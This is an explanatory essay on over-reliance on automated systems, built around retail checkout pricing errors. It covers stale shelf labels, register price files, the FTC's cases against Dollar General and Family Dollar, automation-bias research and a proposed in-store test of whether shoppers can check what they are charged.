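# Over-reliance on automated systems when no human alternative exists: the case of retail pricing errors

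## What it means to depend on a system with no human alternative

A shop's checkout is an automated system that few people can avoid. The register, staffed or self-service, reads a barcode, looks the product up in a database called the price file, and charges the price it finds there. The shelf label, which the shopper read before picking the item up, is a separate record. Staff have to keep the two in agreement across thousands of products, and sometimes they fail. The shopper then pays the price in the file unless somebody notices the difference and has the power to correct it. People face much the same arrangement in banks, hospitals and benefit offices, but it is unusually easy to study in shops.

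In Butler County, Ohio, a government inspector found that an 18-egg carton displayed at $3.99 rang up at $6.19, an overcharge of about 55%. The inspector attributed the error to a digital coupon that had not applied properly. The campaign group Kroger Hurts Families included the case in *Kroger's Pricing Problem* (2026), a report on the supermarket chain that draws on Ohio inspection records. ConsumerAffairs, a consumer news site, took the case from that report.

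A shopper buying those eggs could have caught the error by remembering the price on the shelf label and checking it against the screen as the eggs were scanned. The cashier had less chance of catching it, because a carton normally has a barcode but no price, and the screen shows only the price from the price file. A manager could have corrected the charge, but only after a complaint. The inspector caught it because inspectors visit stores to compare shelf prices with checkout prices.

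### Doing, checking and overruling

A human alternative is a person who can do the task, check the result or overrule the system, and whom the affected person can reach in practice. Doing the task means working out the price without the system. Checking requires independent knowledge of what the price should be, and time to look. Overruling requires authority and a key or code that makes the till accept the correction, which retailers call an override. An employee at head office may be able to edit the price file, but a customer at the till with a queue behind them cannot reach that employee in practice.

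A staffed till may not provide a human alternative, because the cashier moves the goods and takes the money while the computer does the pricing. Retail Brew's *Investigation finds Kroger is overcharging shoppers for items advertised as on sale* (2025) describes Kroger's "Make It Right" policy, under which workers can correct a price case by case. They do so when a customer points out a discrepancy, but many customers never notice one, and the power to overrule goes unused because nobody at the till is checking. The opposite failure also occurs. Branch managers whom the British Post Office prosecuted over shortfalls in its Horizon accounting software could dispute the figures but could not get anyone to overrule them.

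### Over-reliance, automation bias and complacency

Over-reliance means accepting an automated system's output more often than its accuracy justifies. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews definitions from several disciplines and distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but so do a shortage of time and a heavy workload.

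Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to miss a problem the system does not flag, when other available information shows the system is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both forms from aviation and monitoring tasks, and adds that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A shopper shows automation bias if she remembers a price of $3.99, sees $6.19 at checkout and decides she must have misread the label.

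Complacency means checking a system less than its failure rate calls for because it usually works. A cashier who has watched thousands of correct prices go by and no longer reads the screen is complacent, though the word sounds harsher than the behaviour deserves. According to the research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. For a cashier, those manual tasks include bagging, greeting customers and taking payment.

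### Why "trust it less" is poor advice here

The standard remedy for over-reliance is to adjust people's trust to match what the system can do. That suits a doctor or a programmer who can put the software aside. Shoppers are given similar advice. In 1996 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, publicised tips telling them to watch the scanner, check the receipt and "jot your own prices down on items" while walking round the store. ConsumerAffairs now suggests photographing the shelf tag.

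A little arithmetic shows how much this can achieve. Let *p* be the chance that the register overcharges for an item, *d* the average size of an overcharge, *n* the chance that somebody notices, and *r* the chance that noticing gets the money back. The expected loss on each item is

*p* × *d* × (1 − *n* × *r*).

Distrust can raise *n*, but it doesn't change *p* or *d*, which depend on how the store runs its price file and labels. It also has little effect on *r*, which depends on whether anyone at the store can and will overrule the register, and when *r* is zero, a suspicious shopper loses as much as a trusting one.

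Crooks and Liars (2025), quoting an investigation by *The Guardian*, reported that at Derek and Allison Hadfield's local Kroger in Belpre, Ohio, pizzas on sale for $1 rang up at $1.25 and a $2.49 jar of garlic at $3.99. Allison Hadfield told the state's attorney general that the listed price was wrong almost every time she went, and she was still shopping there when she complained. Ibrahim and colleagues report that definitions of over-reliance largely agree in tracing it to misplaced trust or expectations. The Hadfields' case does not fit those definitions, because she had come to expect the register to be wrong. Belpre has about 6,600 people, and a shopper in a town that small may have few other places to buy food.

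Even shoppers who could check prices may be right not to bother. In the food stores that inspectors visited for the FTC's *Price Check II* (1998), 1.36% of items rang up too high, by an average of 66 cents. At those rates, a basket of 40 items would average about 36 cents in overcharges, against about 31 cents in undercharges. Few people would spend ten minutes walking back round the aisles for that. The store has more reason to check, because one wrong entry can affect everyone who buys the product. The more useful question is therefore whether the store, rather than the shopper, over-relies on the price file.

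However, distrustful customers complain, and complaints can bring inspectors, so suspicion may eventually lower *p* for everybody. This process is slow and uncertain. Retail Brew mentions an Ohio couple who filed three complaints with the attorney general about their local store, and expired tags still turned up there afterwards.

### From the sticker to the price file

Before scanners, clerks marked each package with its price, and the cashier read it and keyed it in. The package carried the reference price, which is the displayed price anyone can use to check whether a charge is correct.

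Supermarkets had wanted to replace that system for some time. Bloom (1976), in *Consumerism and Technological Change*, traced the push to a 1966 seminar where Kroger asked equipment makers what technology the food trade needed, and an automatic checkout topped the list. A Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio, installed the first scanner on trial in 1974. Grinnell's *Re-pricing in Grocery Stores*, published in a US Department of Agriculture magazine, reported that about 3,500 of the country's roughly 25,000 supermarkets had scanners by April 1981. Grinnell noted that these stores could stop marking packages altogether, put a tag on the shelf and keep the working price in the computer's memory, although six states still required the marks.

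Without price stickers on packages, cashiers no longer saw a price on each item they handled, and shoppers could no longer compare that price with the register's display or, at home, with the receipt. Stein's *Consumer Reaction to the UPC*, a 1977 University of Missouri guide, raised this objection early and reported the fear that a store would change the price in the computer but not on the shelf label. It also cited a study for the grocery industry's own committee on barcodes, which found that shoppers in scanner stores correctly recalled 56% of the prices in their baskets, against 71% in conventional stores. Only 5% of scanner-store shoppers used the register tape to compare prices at home, while 41% of conventional-store shoppers used the marks on packages. The study compared different shoppers in different stores, so the scanner may not account for the whole gap. The committee still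 recommended that stores continue marking items.

Grinnell considered a store that has to leave old prices on old stock while its computer holds one price for every package. He reasoned that customers would probably keep quiet if their package showed a higher price than the register charged, and would probably complain if it showed a lower one. The sticker let them check the charge without having to remember the price or walk back to the aisle.

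Still, checkout prices were no more accurate in the sticker era. The FTC's *Price Check* (1996) cited studies in which cashiers keying prices by hand got between 4.4% and 16% of them wrong, while inspectors in the same report found 4.82% of scanned items mispriced. Marking items also cost an average supermarket an estimated $154,000 a year. *When Little Things Mean a Lot*, a study of item-pricing laws, estimated that their costs were at least ten times their benefits, even on the generous assumption that the laws prevented every pricing error. That estimate counts only prevented errors as a benefit, not the easier price comparison that Stein cared about, but the gap is wide enough that bringing stickers back is hard to defend on accuracy alone.

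Since January 2013, Massachusetts grocers have been able to stop marking prices on individual items if they install one price-check scanner in the aisles for every 5,000 square feet, according to Consumer World, a consumer advocacy site. The scanners give shoppers back a way to check prices, provided that they work and shoppers use them. The site's founder complained that stores promptly dropped the stickers and then neglected the scanner requirement.

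### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), published while supermarkets were still installing scanners, describes what tends to happen to the people who remain after a company automates a task. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits. She began with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, which amount to watching the system and taking over when it fails.

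Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which even an experienced operator may lose after months of only monitoring. Failures also tend to be unusual, so the person who steps in needs to be better than average at the job. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would never acquire them.

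Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can reduce the need for constant watching, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. Bainbridge called asking a person to confirm that it decides correctly "an impossible task".

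Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to the checkout. Cashiers who keyed in every price had reason to learn what things cost. Cashiers who scan items handle the exceptions, such as a coupon that has not applied or a disputed charge, and get little practice at judging prices. But it takes little skill to notice that a scanned price of $6.19 is higher than the correct price of $3.99. Cashiers mostly lack the correct price, which a store can supply far more cheaply than a plant can rebuild lost expertise. The point about vigilance applies better. Wrong prices are rare and look the same on the screen as right ones, whereas Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Her evidence came largely from plant operators and pilots, so applying it to shop staff remains an inference.

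### Why prices make a good test case

A procedure that US weights and measures officials adopted in 1995 defines a pricing error as any difference between the price charged and the lowest price advertised, quoted, posted or marked for the item. An inspector can therefore identify an error without deciding what the item should cost. If the price file is up to date and the shelf label is a week old, a lower price on the label is still the correct price.

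With a rule like that, officials can count errors, as they have for decades. Inspectors for the FTC's 1998 report checked 107,096 items in 1,033 stores and found about one in 30 mispriced. Local inspectors still work in much the same way. CBS News' *Price check* describes a team in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, that typically scans 50 random items and requires 98% accuracy. The N.C. Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services (2026) follows up when overcharges exceed 2% of the sample, and it collected fines from 11 stores in the first quarter of 2026. But the method depends on a displayed price. Pennsylvania does not require shelf pricing, so the Bucks County inspectors cannot check for errors in a store that posts no prices.

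Decisions about benefits, credit and medical care often can't be checked against a known right answer. Whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit may depend on disputed facts about income or disability. A lender that turns an applicant down never learns whether that person would have repaid. Ibrahim and colleagues reasonably count medicine among the fields where outcomes can show whether the system was right, but an outcome may take months to arrive and may have several explanations. An agency or hospital that wants an error rate has to pay experts to decide a sample of cases again, and the experts may disagree. If shoppers and cashiers miss errors when the correct price is on a label a few aisles away, claimants and patients are unlikely to do better with nothing similar to check.

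## Tracing how a wrong price reaches the checkout

Many wrong prices start as routine price changes. Head office decides to raise a product's price, an employee there edits the price file, and the shop has two prices for the item until someone replaces the shelf label. Errors can enter at any stage between that edit and the printed receipt, and the stage largely determines who could notice the error and whether the shop or the shopper gains.

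### From head office to the receipt

A typing mistake in the price file reaches every store that uses the file, and it can favour either the retailer or the shopper. If a store prints its shelf labels from the same file, the shelf and the register will show the same wrong price, so an inspector who compares them finds nothing wrong. The only people who can catch the mistake are those who know what head office meant to charge and shoppers who know the product well enough to find the price absurd.

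Next, the registers receive the new prices. If the transfer fails, they may keep charging the old price after the shelf label has changed, so shoppers pay less than the label shows after a price rise and more after a cut. In March 2024, a data feed failed at Walmart, and self-checkouts at a reported 1,600 stores charged wrong prices. Staff could not have prevented this by keeping labels up to date. A broken feed can misprice goods in hundreds of stores on the same morning, whereas a missed label misleads customers in only one. Head office should find the broken feed easier to spot, though, because complaints arrive from many places at once.

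Shoppers can catch a wrong charge on the checkout screen only if the screen is visible to them. At one branch of Dollar General, a US discount chain with more than 20,000 stores, the running list of items and prices allegedly faced only the employee. The allegation comes from the government's 2026 complaint against the company, summarised in the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC’s Dollar General Suit Confirms Affordability Is On The Agenda* (2026).

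Employees still replace paper shelf labels by hand, printing each new label, finding the right spot among thousands and removing the old one. They can miss a label or put it under the wrong product, and products can also end up on the wrong shelf. In June 2019, a shopper in Northfield, Vermont, complained that liquid soap from a Dollar General shelf marked "$1 Deals" had rung up at $6, and another soap from the same kind of shelf at $3. Abrams (2023), of the Vermont attorney general's office, released the complaint in response to a public records request. The cashier told the shopper that somebody must have misplaced the soap, then blamed upper management. The shopper replied that several bottles of it had been standing together. Nobody could tell from the till who was right, because a misplaced bottle, an old sign and a deal missing from the price file all produce the same figure on the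 screen.

A promotion lowers the price and later raises it again, so staff have two chances to fall behind on changing the signs. Shoppers pay less than the shelf shows if the sale sign goes up late, and have little reason to complain, but they pay more if the sign stays up after the sale ends. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC and 20 states sue Dollar General over alleged overcharges* mentions a Massachusetts shopper who reported that trail mix advertised at $2.75 scanned at $5 and that the wrong signs were still up the following week.

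A promotion can also fail at the register. In January 2025 shoppers in at least seven states reported that Family Dollar, a rival discount chain, had refused to honour a "2 for $20" offer on diapers advertised in its app and on shelf tags. A Michigan shopper photographed the tag and took the picture to the till. According to Alabama Public Radio's *Family Dollar settles lawsuit with Alabama, others states, on allegedly overcharging customers* (2026), the shopper reported that the manager called the price wrong and quickly removed the tag. When one offer fails in seven states, a central mistake is a more likely cause than careless staff in every store. Removing the tag kept it from misleading the next shopper, but it also removed the reference price this shopper had relied on.

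Digital coupons add more steps that can fail, since the shopper has to load the coupon in an app and the register has to match it to the purchase. Family Dollar's customers regularly reported that the app did not work and that they could not redeem its "Smart Coupons" at the register. The government's complaint cites internal records of six years of such reports, according to MMR's *FTC and 17 states secure $63 million settlement with Family Dollar Stores*. The $6.19 charge for eggs in Butler County involved the same kind of fault. Because coupons lower prices, the shop nearly always gains when one fails.

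Loose produce often has no barcode, so the cashier or the shopper keys in a code and the scale supplies the weight. A wrong code can overcharge or undercharge the shopper. The criminologist Emmeline Taylor has described an Australian supermarket that found it had sold more carrots than it had stocked, because customers were stealing more expensive goods by entering them as carrots at self-checkouts. A cashier who confuses two kinds of apple can enter the wrong code by mistake, and the register will accept it. The scale also weighs the container unless somebody deducts its weight. That error always overcharges the shopper, who would need a second scale to notice it. In 2014 Whole Foods agreed to pay about $800,000 to settle a case in which Californian city attorneys accused it, among other things, of failing to deduct the weight of salad-bar containers.

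The receipt comes last, and it normally lists the price charged but not the shelf price. A shopper who has forgotten the shelf price can read every line and still miss the error. New York's attorney general also found Dollar General's receipts "difficult to understand", according to Oluponmile's *Dollar General hit with FTC lawsuit over allegedly overcharging shoppers millions*. Kiplinger's *$63 Million Family Dollar Settlement* quotes the FTC's observation, in its case against Family Dollar, that some shoppers discover an overcharge only at home and others may never discover it.

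### When the register changes before the label

Two federal cases from late 2026 concern differences between register and shelf prices. On 26 October the FTC (2026) and 20 states sued Dollar General, alleging that it routinely charged customers more at the register than the prices it displayed. Their complaint, summarised in Abasto's food-trade article *Dollar General Lawsuit*, describes how the stores update prices. New prices usually arrive weekly, along with adhesive labels that employees are meant to put up in a five-hour shift known as "Compliance Tuesday". The registers apply the new prices whether or not employees have finished putting up the labels.

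The FTC and the states say that thinly staffed stores often do not finish changing their price tags. They cite a former assistant manager in Illinois who said she worked most of her shifts alone, so she would have had to serve customers and change tags at the same time. They also cite a press report, mentioned by Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, of a former employee who said she sometimes threw new tags away. Discarding a tag is worse than posting it late, because the next employee cannot see that work remains.

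In a complaint of 12 November, the FTC and 17 states described a similar flaw in Family Dollar's routine. They said new prices took effect at the register automatically on a fixed schedule, whether or not stores had put up the matching labels. Internal documents allegedly called these forced activation dates "High Risk", according to another law firm's summary, Kelley Drye & Warren's *FTC And 17 States Settle Pricing Inaccuracy Allegations With Family Dollar* (2026). Arizona had already named changing register prices before shelf prices as a recurring cause of the errors its inspectors had found, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Secures Consent Judgment Against Family Dollar*.

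In both accounts, the register's price changes on a schedule, a person changes the shelf label, and the software doesn't link the two. The company over-relies on the schedule by charging the new price once the date arrives, even though the label may still show the old one. Software that delayed a price increase until someone confirmed the new label would prevent these overcharges, and electronic labels would let staff update prices without going to the shelf.

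No court has ruled on the allegations against Dollar General, and the company denies them. *FTC and 20 states sue Dollar General* (Arshad, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "Our goal is 100% accuracy between shelf and register prices in every store." The company conceded that occasional discrepancies can occur and said it expects employees to correct them for the customer. It denied wilfully disregarding its customers' need for affordable goods. It also told investors that the regulators' estimate of harm rests on unsupported assumptions and that it would defend itself vigorously. Family Dollar agreed to settle on the day the government filed its complaint, and Alabama Public Radio reported that the settlement still needed a judge's approval.

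### How stale labels accumulate

Small weekly shortfalls in replacing price labels can add up. Suppose a store has 8,000 labels, changes 400 prices a week and replaces 90% of the affected labels on time. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from either chain. Each week, 40 labels are left out of date. If nobody catches up, the store has 160 outdated labels after four weeks, or 2% of the total. Under the inspection procedure that 33 states follow, a store fails when more than 2% of the sampled items are mispriced.

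That simple sum slightly overstates the growth, because some stale labels come up for another price change and this time somebody replaces them. If the changes fall on products at random, each label has a 5% chance of a new price in any week. Let *s* be the share of labels that are stale. The following week's share is then

0.95 × *s* + 0.05 × 0.10.

The first term covers the labels whose price did not change, so they remain correct or stale as before. The second covers the 5% whose price changed, of which staff miss a tenth. In a store that starts with no errors, the share of stale labels reaches about 1.9% after four weeks, 4.6% after twelve and 9.3% after a year.

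The share of wrong labels never passes 10%, the share of price changes that staff miss. In the long run, each label is right or wrong depending on whether staff made its latest change, so the error rate settles at the miss rate. The number of weekly changes affects only how quickly the store gets there. With no other checks, a store where staff make nine label changes in ten on time is heading for one wrong label in ten, though a manager might be fairly pleased with that completion rate.

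Real stores also correct labels when a customer complains or an audit finds an error. If staff in this example found and replaced a fifth of the leftover stale labels each week, the error rate would settle at about 2%. Finding the labels costs more than replacing them, because an employee who doesn't know which ones are stale has to scan the shelves. In late 2022, an internal audit found error rates above 2% at 15 of Dollar General's 39 Vermont stores. Kelly Collier, one of the company's lawyers, told the state in an email among the records Abrams released that the 15 stores would get extra labour to scan every item.

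Collier attributed the errors partly to a large increase in price changes as suppliers charged more. The example shows how such an increase could leave many more labels out of date. Suppose the 360 labels that go up on time are all one employee can put up in a five-hour shift, at 50 seconds each. If inflation increases the number of changes by a quarter, from 400 to 500, and the shift stays the same, the employee misses 140 labels instead of 40, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 28%.

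### Why late labels mostly cost the shopper

A stale-label error is as large as the price change behind it. If a jar goes from $3.00 to $3.50 and the label stays at $3.00, the register overcharges the shopper by 50 cents. If the jar goes from $3.50 to $3.00 and the label stays at $3.50, the register undercharges by 50 cents. Whether a late label benefits the store or the shopper therefore depends on whether the price rose or fell. If staff miss 40 labels in a week, 32 for price rises and eight for cuts, the store has 32 new overcharges and eight new undercharges.

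The FTC and the states allege that Dollar General's core price changes are generally increases, so that an outdated label usually means an overcharge. Inspection results fit that account. A cleveland.com review of Ohio records, quoted in *Dollar General Overcharges ‘Hundreds of Thousands’ of Customers, Lawsuit Alleges* (Cyrus, 2024), found price tags that were two years old. Most of the mispriced items cost between five cents and a dollar more than the tag showed, and items were only rarely a few cents cheaper. In Missouri, which has brought its own case, St. Louis Magazine's *Dollar General’s deceptive pricing has Missouri AG pushing for restitution* noted a few items that rang up below the tag price.

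FTC investigators also shopped at four Dollar General stores in early 2026. According to Victoria, in *Dollar General Is Being Sued by the FTC and 20 States*, 30 of the 236 items they bought rang up at the wrong price, and each of the four baskets had a net overcharge of between $2.60 and $4.07. The total was $13.57, or about 45 cents per mispriced item. Four baskets are too few to represent a chain of that size, but they suggest how small an overcharge a customer would have to notice.

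Pricing errors have not always favoured the shop so heavily. At the rates the FTC found in food stores for its 1998 report, overcharges and undercharges on a basket nearly cancelled out. Inspectors visited many kinds of food retailer at a time of low inflation, so the results are only loosely comparable with those from two discount chains. They do suggest that using scanners with paper labels does not necessarily bias errors towards the shop.

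Complaints are a poor guide to whether pricing errors tend to be overcharges or undercharges. Dollar General logged at least 29,265 complaints under the heading "Did Not Honor Marked Price" between January 2023 and March 2026. Customers rarely complain about paying too little, so such a count would look one-sided even at a store where overcharges and undercharges were equally common. Inspectors who record every error of both kinds give a better picture.

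### Honest error or tolerated profit

Marc Dann, a former Ohio attorney general whose law firm has brought class actions against Dollar General, told Cyrus there was "no question" the company knew it had a problem, and spoke of stealing a little from millions of people a day. St. Louis Magazine suggested a more innocent explanation for the Missouri evidence, that clerks at thinly staffed stores fail to keep the tags up to date when prices rise quickly. A 2025 investigation by *The Guardian*, described by Arshad, concluded that the overcharges often stemmed from minimal staffing across the industry. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Do all those low dollar store prices really add up?*, the stores blamed employees for letting the tags go out of date.

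These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. An employee who misses a label gains nothing from it, but the company, which sets the length of shifts and the date a new price takes effect, collects the higher price on every sale until someone changes the label. The error doesn't show up in the company's accounts, because the takings match the price file. Delaying a price rise until the labels are ready would cost the company money, and so would longer shifts, while a late label costs it nothing unless a customer or an inspector objects. The company could therefore collect a good deal of money from mistakes that nobody intended.

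Collier's email supports both readings. She was writing to a regulator on her employer's behalf and had reason to choose a sympathetic explanation. But she blamed more price changes and turnover among district and regional managers, which is plausible and consistent with what we would expect from the arithmetic. The email also shows that the company's own audits had found the problem by December 2022, nearly four years before the federal case. After that, Dollar General could hardly call errors in those stores a surprise, though it did report corrective steps, and Vermont is a small part of its business.

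Comparing price rises with price cuts separates the two explanations better than the direction of the errors alone, because rising prices and late labels would produce mostly overcharges even in a company that was trying hard. If staff are just behind, they should miss rises and cuts at about the same rate, so overcharges should make up about the same share of stale-label errors as rises do of all price changes. If 80% of a chain's changes are rises but 98% of its stale-label errors are overcharges, staff are putting up the labels for cuts first. The cause could still be innocent, since a shop wants customers to see its bargains, but the difference would show that staff can post labels on time when the company cares about them. The price file records when each price changed, so a company that also logged its label replacements could run this test on itself.

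Staffing requirements in two states offer another test. Arizona required Family Dollar to add 10,000 labour hours a year for pricing work over two years, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Dave Sunday Obtains $1.55 Million Settlement with Dollar General* lists a duty to keep enough staff to update shelf tags at least weekly. If errors fall in those states and not in comparable ones, labour was the bottleneck, and the companies could have paid for more of it earlier. That result would not show whether they knew the cost and chose not to pay it. *Could more store associates solve Dollar General’s FTC woes?* (James, 2026) reports that Dollar General's chief executive, Todd Vasos, said on 3 December that the company was happy with its current spending on store labour, but would not comment specifically on the lawsuit.

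The most telling evidence would be a record of what senior managers knew and decided, such as an estimate of what the overcharges brought in or a proposal for longer label shifts that someone rejected to save money. For Family Dollar, the phrase "High Risk" comes close. If the FTC has reported it fairly, people inside the company expected the forced activation dates to cause errors, and the prices went live anyway. That is hard to describe as simple oversight, although it doesn't show that anyone wanted the errors. Kelley Drye & Warren quote a January 2026 internal finding that Ohio stores were not aware of an earlier settlement's terms, which looks more like disorganisation than intent.

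Less evidence is public on this point in the case against Dollar General. The FTC and the states allege that executives knew of the problem through audits, failed inspections and earlier settlements, and that *The Guardian*'s article prompted discussion that reached the chief executive. But the public copy of the complaint is heavily redacted where it describes internal audits and executives' emails. The court may never have to decide on motive, because the FTC's main claim, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explain it, is only that the company advertised one price and charged a higher one.

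## Testing whether shoppers can check what they are charged

Dollar General's policy of correcting wrong prices at the till depends on shoppers checking their own bills. A store can roughly estimate the chance that somebody notices an overcharge (*n* in the formula for a shopper's expected loss) by testing how much its labels, screens and receipts let shoppers check.

### A walk-through test

To catch an overcharge, a shopper has to see the displayed price, remember it until she reaches the till, see the price charged before paying, and think a complaint worth the trouble. If she misses the price on the screen, she can still check the receipt, provided she can understand it. Failing at one step usually makes the others useless. For example, remembering the displayed price doesn't help her at the till if the screen faces the cashier.

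A manager or inspector can go through the stages in order, with a few volunteers who don't know the store's prices:

1. Give each volunteer a list of ten products, including a few on promotion, one with a digital coupon and one sold loose. Let them shop at their usual pace while somebody follows and writes down the lowest price displayed for each product. Note every label that is missing, hidden or hard to match to its product.
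2. On the way to the till, ask the volunteers what each item should cost. Where they can't name a price, offer two and ask which one they saw.
3. Stand where customers stand at the till. Check that the name and price of each item are readable as the cashier scans it, and that every discount appears before payment.
4. Hand the receipt to a volunteer who did not do the shopping, and ask what the customer paid for three particular items after discounts.
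5. If the basket contains a wrong price, have a volunteer report it, and time how long the refund takes.

A planted error tests all the stages at once. Before the store opens, the manager labels one product on the list with a price slightly below the register price, then removes the label after the test. If two out of ten volunteers catch the difference, the estimate of *n* is 20%. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and volunteers who know they are being watched will probably pay more attention than ordinary customers. Even so, if no volunteer catches the error, ordinary customers would probably miss it too.

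### What shoppers remember

Dickson and Sawyer (1986), in *Point-of-Purchase Behavior and Price Perceptions of Supermarket Shoppers*, reported on 800 shoppers in four stores of one supermarket chain. Interviewers stopped shoppers immediately after they picked up margarine, coffee, toothpaste or cereal. The shoppers had taken an average of 12 seconds from approaching the display to putting the product in the cart, and 58% had checked its price. When asked what it cost, 47% gave the exact price, 32% gave a wrong one, and 21% could not or would not guess. Including those who were exactly right, 56% of shoppers came within 5% of the true price.

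These people had chosen the product seconds earlier and still had it in front of them. Some would have forgotten the price by the time they reached the till with a full cart, so 47% is better read as an upper limit on exact recall at the checkout. Other researchers repeated the exercise with coffee buyers, and again only about half could name the exact price. Results in other studies vary with how many prices people have to recall, how researchers ask the question and whether people are rewarded for correct answers.

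Just under half of the shoppers who had picked up a product on special offer knew that it was on offer. Only 13% of those who knew, or about 6% of the whole group, also knew the size of the reduction. Shoppers seem to know least about promotional prices, which are also especially likely to be wrong.

Recall may be too strict a test, though. *Measuring the Price Knowledge Shoppers Bring to the Store* argues that recall surveys measure price knowledge imperfectly, and combines recall with tests of whether people recognise a price or a deal. Recognition is closer to what happens at the till. A shopper who could not have named the price of the eggs may still see $6.19 on the screen and feel that it is wrong. Recall studies probably understate how many people could catch a large error. They are a better guide to how many could catch a small one, because a shopper who only roughly knows a price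 is unlikely to notice an extra 25 cents.

Managers may overestimate how much shoppers check what they are charged. Urbany, Dickson and Sawyer (2000), in *Insights into cross- and within-store price search*, surveyed consumers and grocery executives in a large midwestern market. The executives estimated fairly well how many people shopped at one store or several, but they overestimated how much shoppers compared prices. Comparing prices before buying differs from checking a bill, but an executive who overestimates one could easily overestimate the other.

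### The screen and the receipt

NIST, the US government's measurement institute, publishes the *Examination Procedure for Price Verification* (2026), which 33 states follow. Inspectors using it check that a customer can read the register's display from some "reasonable" position. NIST writes that the importance of this access "cannot be overstated". Shoppers who can't follow the prices during scanning have to pay before they get a receipt to check, so correcting an error requires a refund. The screen at one Dollar General branch allegedly faced only the employee, which would have kept shoppers from catching errors before paying, when they are easier to correct.

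Shoppers can still miss pricing errors when the screen faces them. According to Kiplinger's summary of the FTC's complaint against Family Dollar, a cashier can scan items quickly, and shoppers reasonably assume the shelf price will apply. ConsumerAffairs also warns that some discounts appear only after the last item is scanned, or when the register totals the bill. Until then, a shopper who sees the full price for a product on offer can't tell whether the discount has failed or is still to come. Registers that showed each discount beside its item as it was scanned would remove this doubt.

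Receipts can hide errors in the same way. New York's attorney general found that some Dollar General receipts showed an item's full price but not its discounted price, while others showed neither clearly, according to *Dollar General to give Foodlink $1.875 million in goods in New York* (2026). Suppose a shopper buys three products on offer, and the receipt lists each at full price with a single line for total savings at the bottom. She has to work out what the three discounts should add up to before she can tell whether one is missing. The settlement requires Dollar General to redesign its New York receipts so that item-level discounts and savings appear together. NIST has inspectors verify that receipts are accurate and legible, but a receipt can pass that check and still be hard to use, so asking a stranger to read it, as in the walk-through, is a better test.

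Clark reports in *Georgia joins Dollar General lawsuit over checkout prices* that Georgia's attorney general advises shoppers to check their receipts before leaving the store. A shopper who has forgotten a price can still walk back to the label while she is in the store, but at home she has nothing to compare the receipt with unless she photographed the label. In the study that Stein cited, 5% of scanner-store shoppers used the register tape at home, which gives little reason to count on the receipt as a safeguard. Habits may have changed since then, though, and some people who never compare prices will still notice an absurd charge.

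### Mistakes shoppers make at self-checkout

A shopper at a self-checkout can see the screen, but she is also doing the scanning. ConsumerAffairs lists mistakes that can make shoppers overcharge themselves: scanning a box twice, choosing the wrong variety of tomato, scanning the original barcode instead of the clearance sticker, or entering a quantity of 33 instead of three. It recommends a staffed till for a complicated basket, partly because a shopper who isn't scanning has more chance to watch the prices.

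Such slips are common, though the available figures don't show how often the shopper loses by them. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 British self-checkout users for The Grocer, a trade magazine, 38% said they had put through the wrong loose item and 32.5% had weighed loose items incorrectly. Researchers at the University of Leicester, who measured mistakes and thefts that cost the retailer money, found missed scans in 1% to 4.8% of transactions and wrongly selected items in about 0.2%. Their count excludes mistakes that benefit the store, such as when a shopper buying ordinary tomatoes enters them as organic.

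Double scanning also benefits the store, which is paid twice for one product. However, *Self Checkout*, from the retail research group ECR, describes how it makes the retailer's stock records wrong, and the system may order replacements for goods that never left the shelf. A store can therefore look for double scanning by counting its stock. If there are more boxes on the shelf than the records show, double scanning is one possible cause, along with wrong codes and unrecorded deliveries.

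Price inspections are unlikely to reveal double scans, because an inspector compares the price of each sampled item and is unlikely to scan it twice by accident. Shoppers are better placed to catch a double scan than a wrong price. If a box of cereal is scanned twice, the receipt should list two boxes, and the shopper only has to remember buying one, not what it cost.

Software can also help. The Leicester researchers found that when a screen asked customers to check or rescan an item, they corrected the mistake in more than 80% of cases. Retailers introduced these prompts to reduce their own losses, but a machine could also ask customers to confirm that they meant to buy two boxes, or 33 boxes. Matt Hopkins, who led the study, told The Grocer that the biggest gains come from "designing systems that make accuracy easier for customers", which would include prompts about overcharges as well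 as undercharges.

### How little complaints reveal

A shopper who notices an overcharge may still not dispute it. The average error in the FTC's test purchases at Dollar General was about 45 cents. If recovering that takes five minutes, the shopper earns the equivalent of $5.40 an hour, with other customers watching from the queue. She may also doubt that the store will correct the price. In its case against Family Dollar, the FTC cited repeated complaints that cashiers and managers refused to honour displayed prices. Rewards for reporting errors can make disputing them more worthwhile.

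Few complaints reach Dollar General's records, which list 29,265 about marked prices over 39 months. Victoria gives the number of stores in the federal lawsuit as 20,893, so each store averaged 1.4 logged complaints over that period, or one every 28 months.

Inspectors found errors at a much higher rate than that. In Wisconsin in 2023, Dollar General's registers overcharged for 662 of 7,344 scanned products, or 9%. In Iowa the share was 18%, and stores failed all eight inspections. New York investigators who shopped unannounced at 11 stores paid too much for about 14% of what they bought. These shares probably overstate the problem across the chain, because NIST recommends inspecting stores more often after they fail, and the governments suing had reason to pick striking results.

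Even under cautious assumptions, overcharges far outnumber logged complaints. Suppose a store sells 1,000 items a day and overcharges on only 1% of them. Over 39 months it makes nearly 12,000 overcharges, so 1.4 complaints would mean about one for every 8,500. The sales figure is illustrative, and the true number of objections must be higher than the number logged, because the total covers only one category of complaint and a customer who gets a refund at the till may leave no record.

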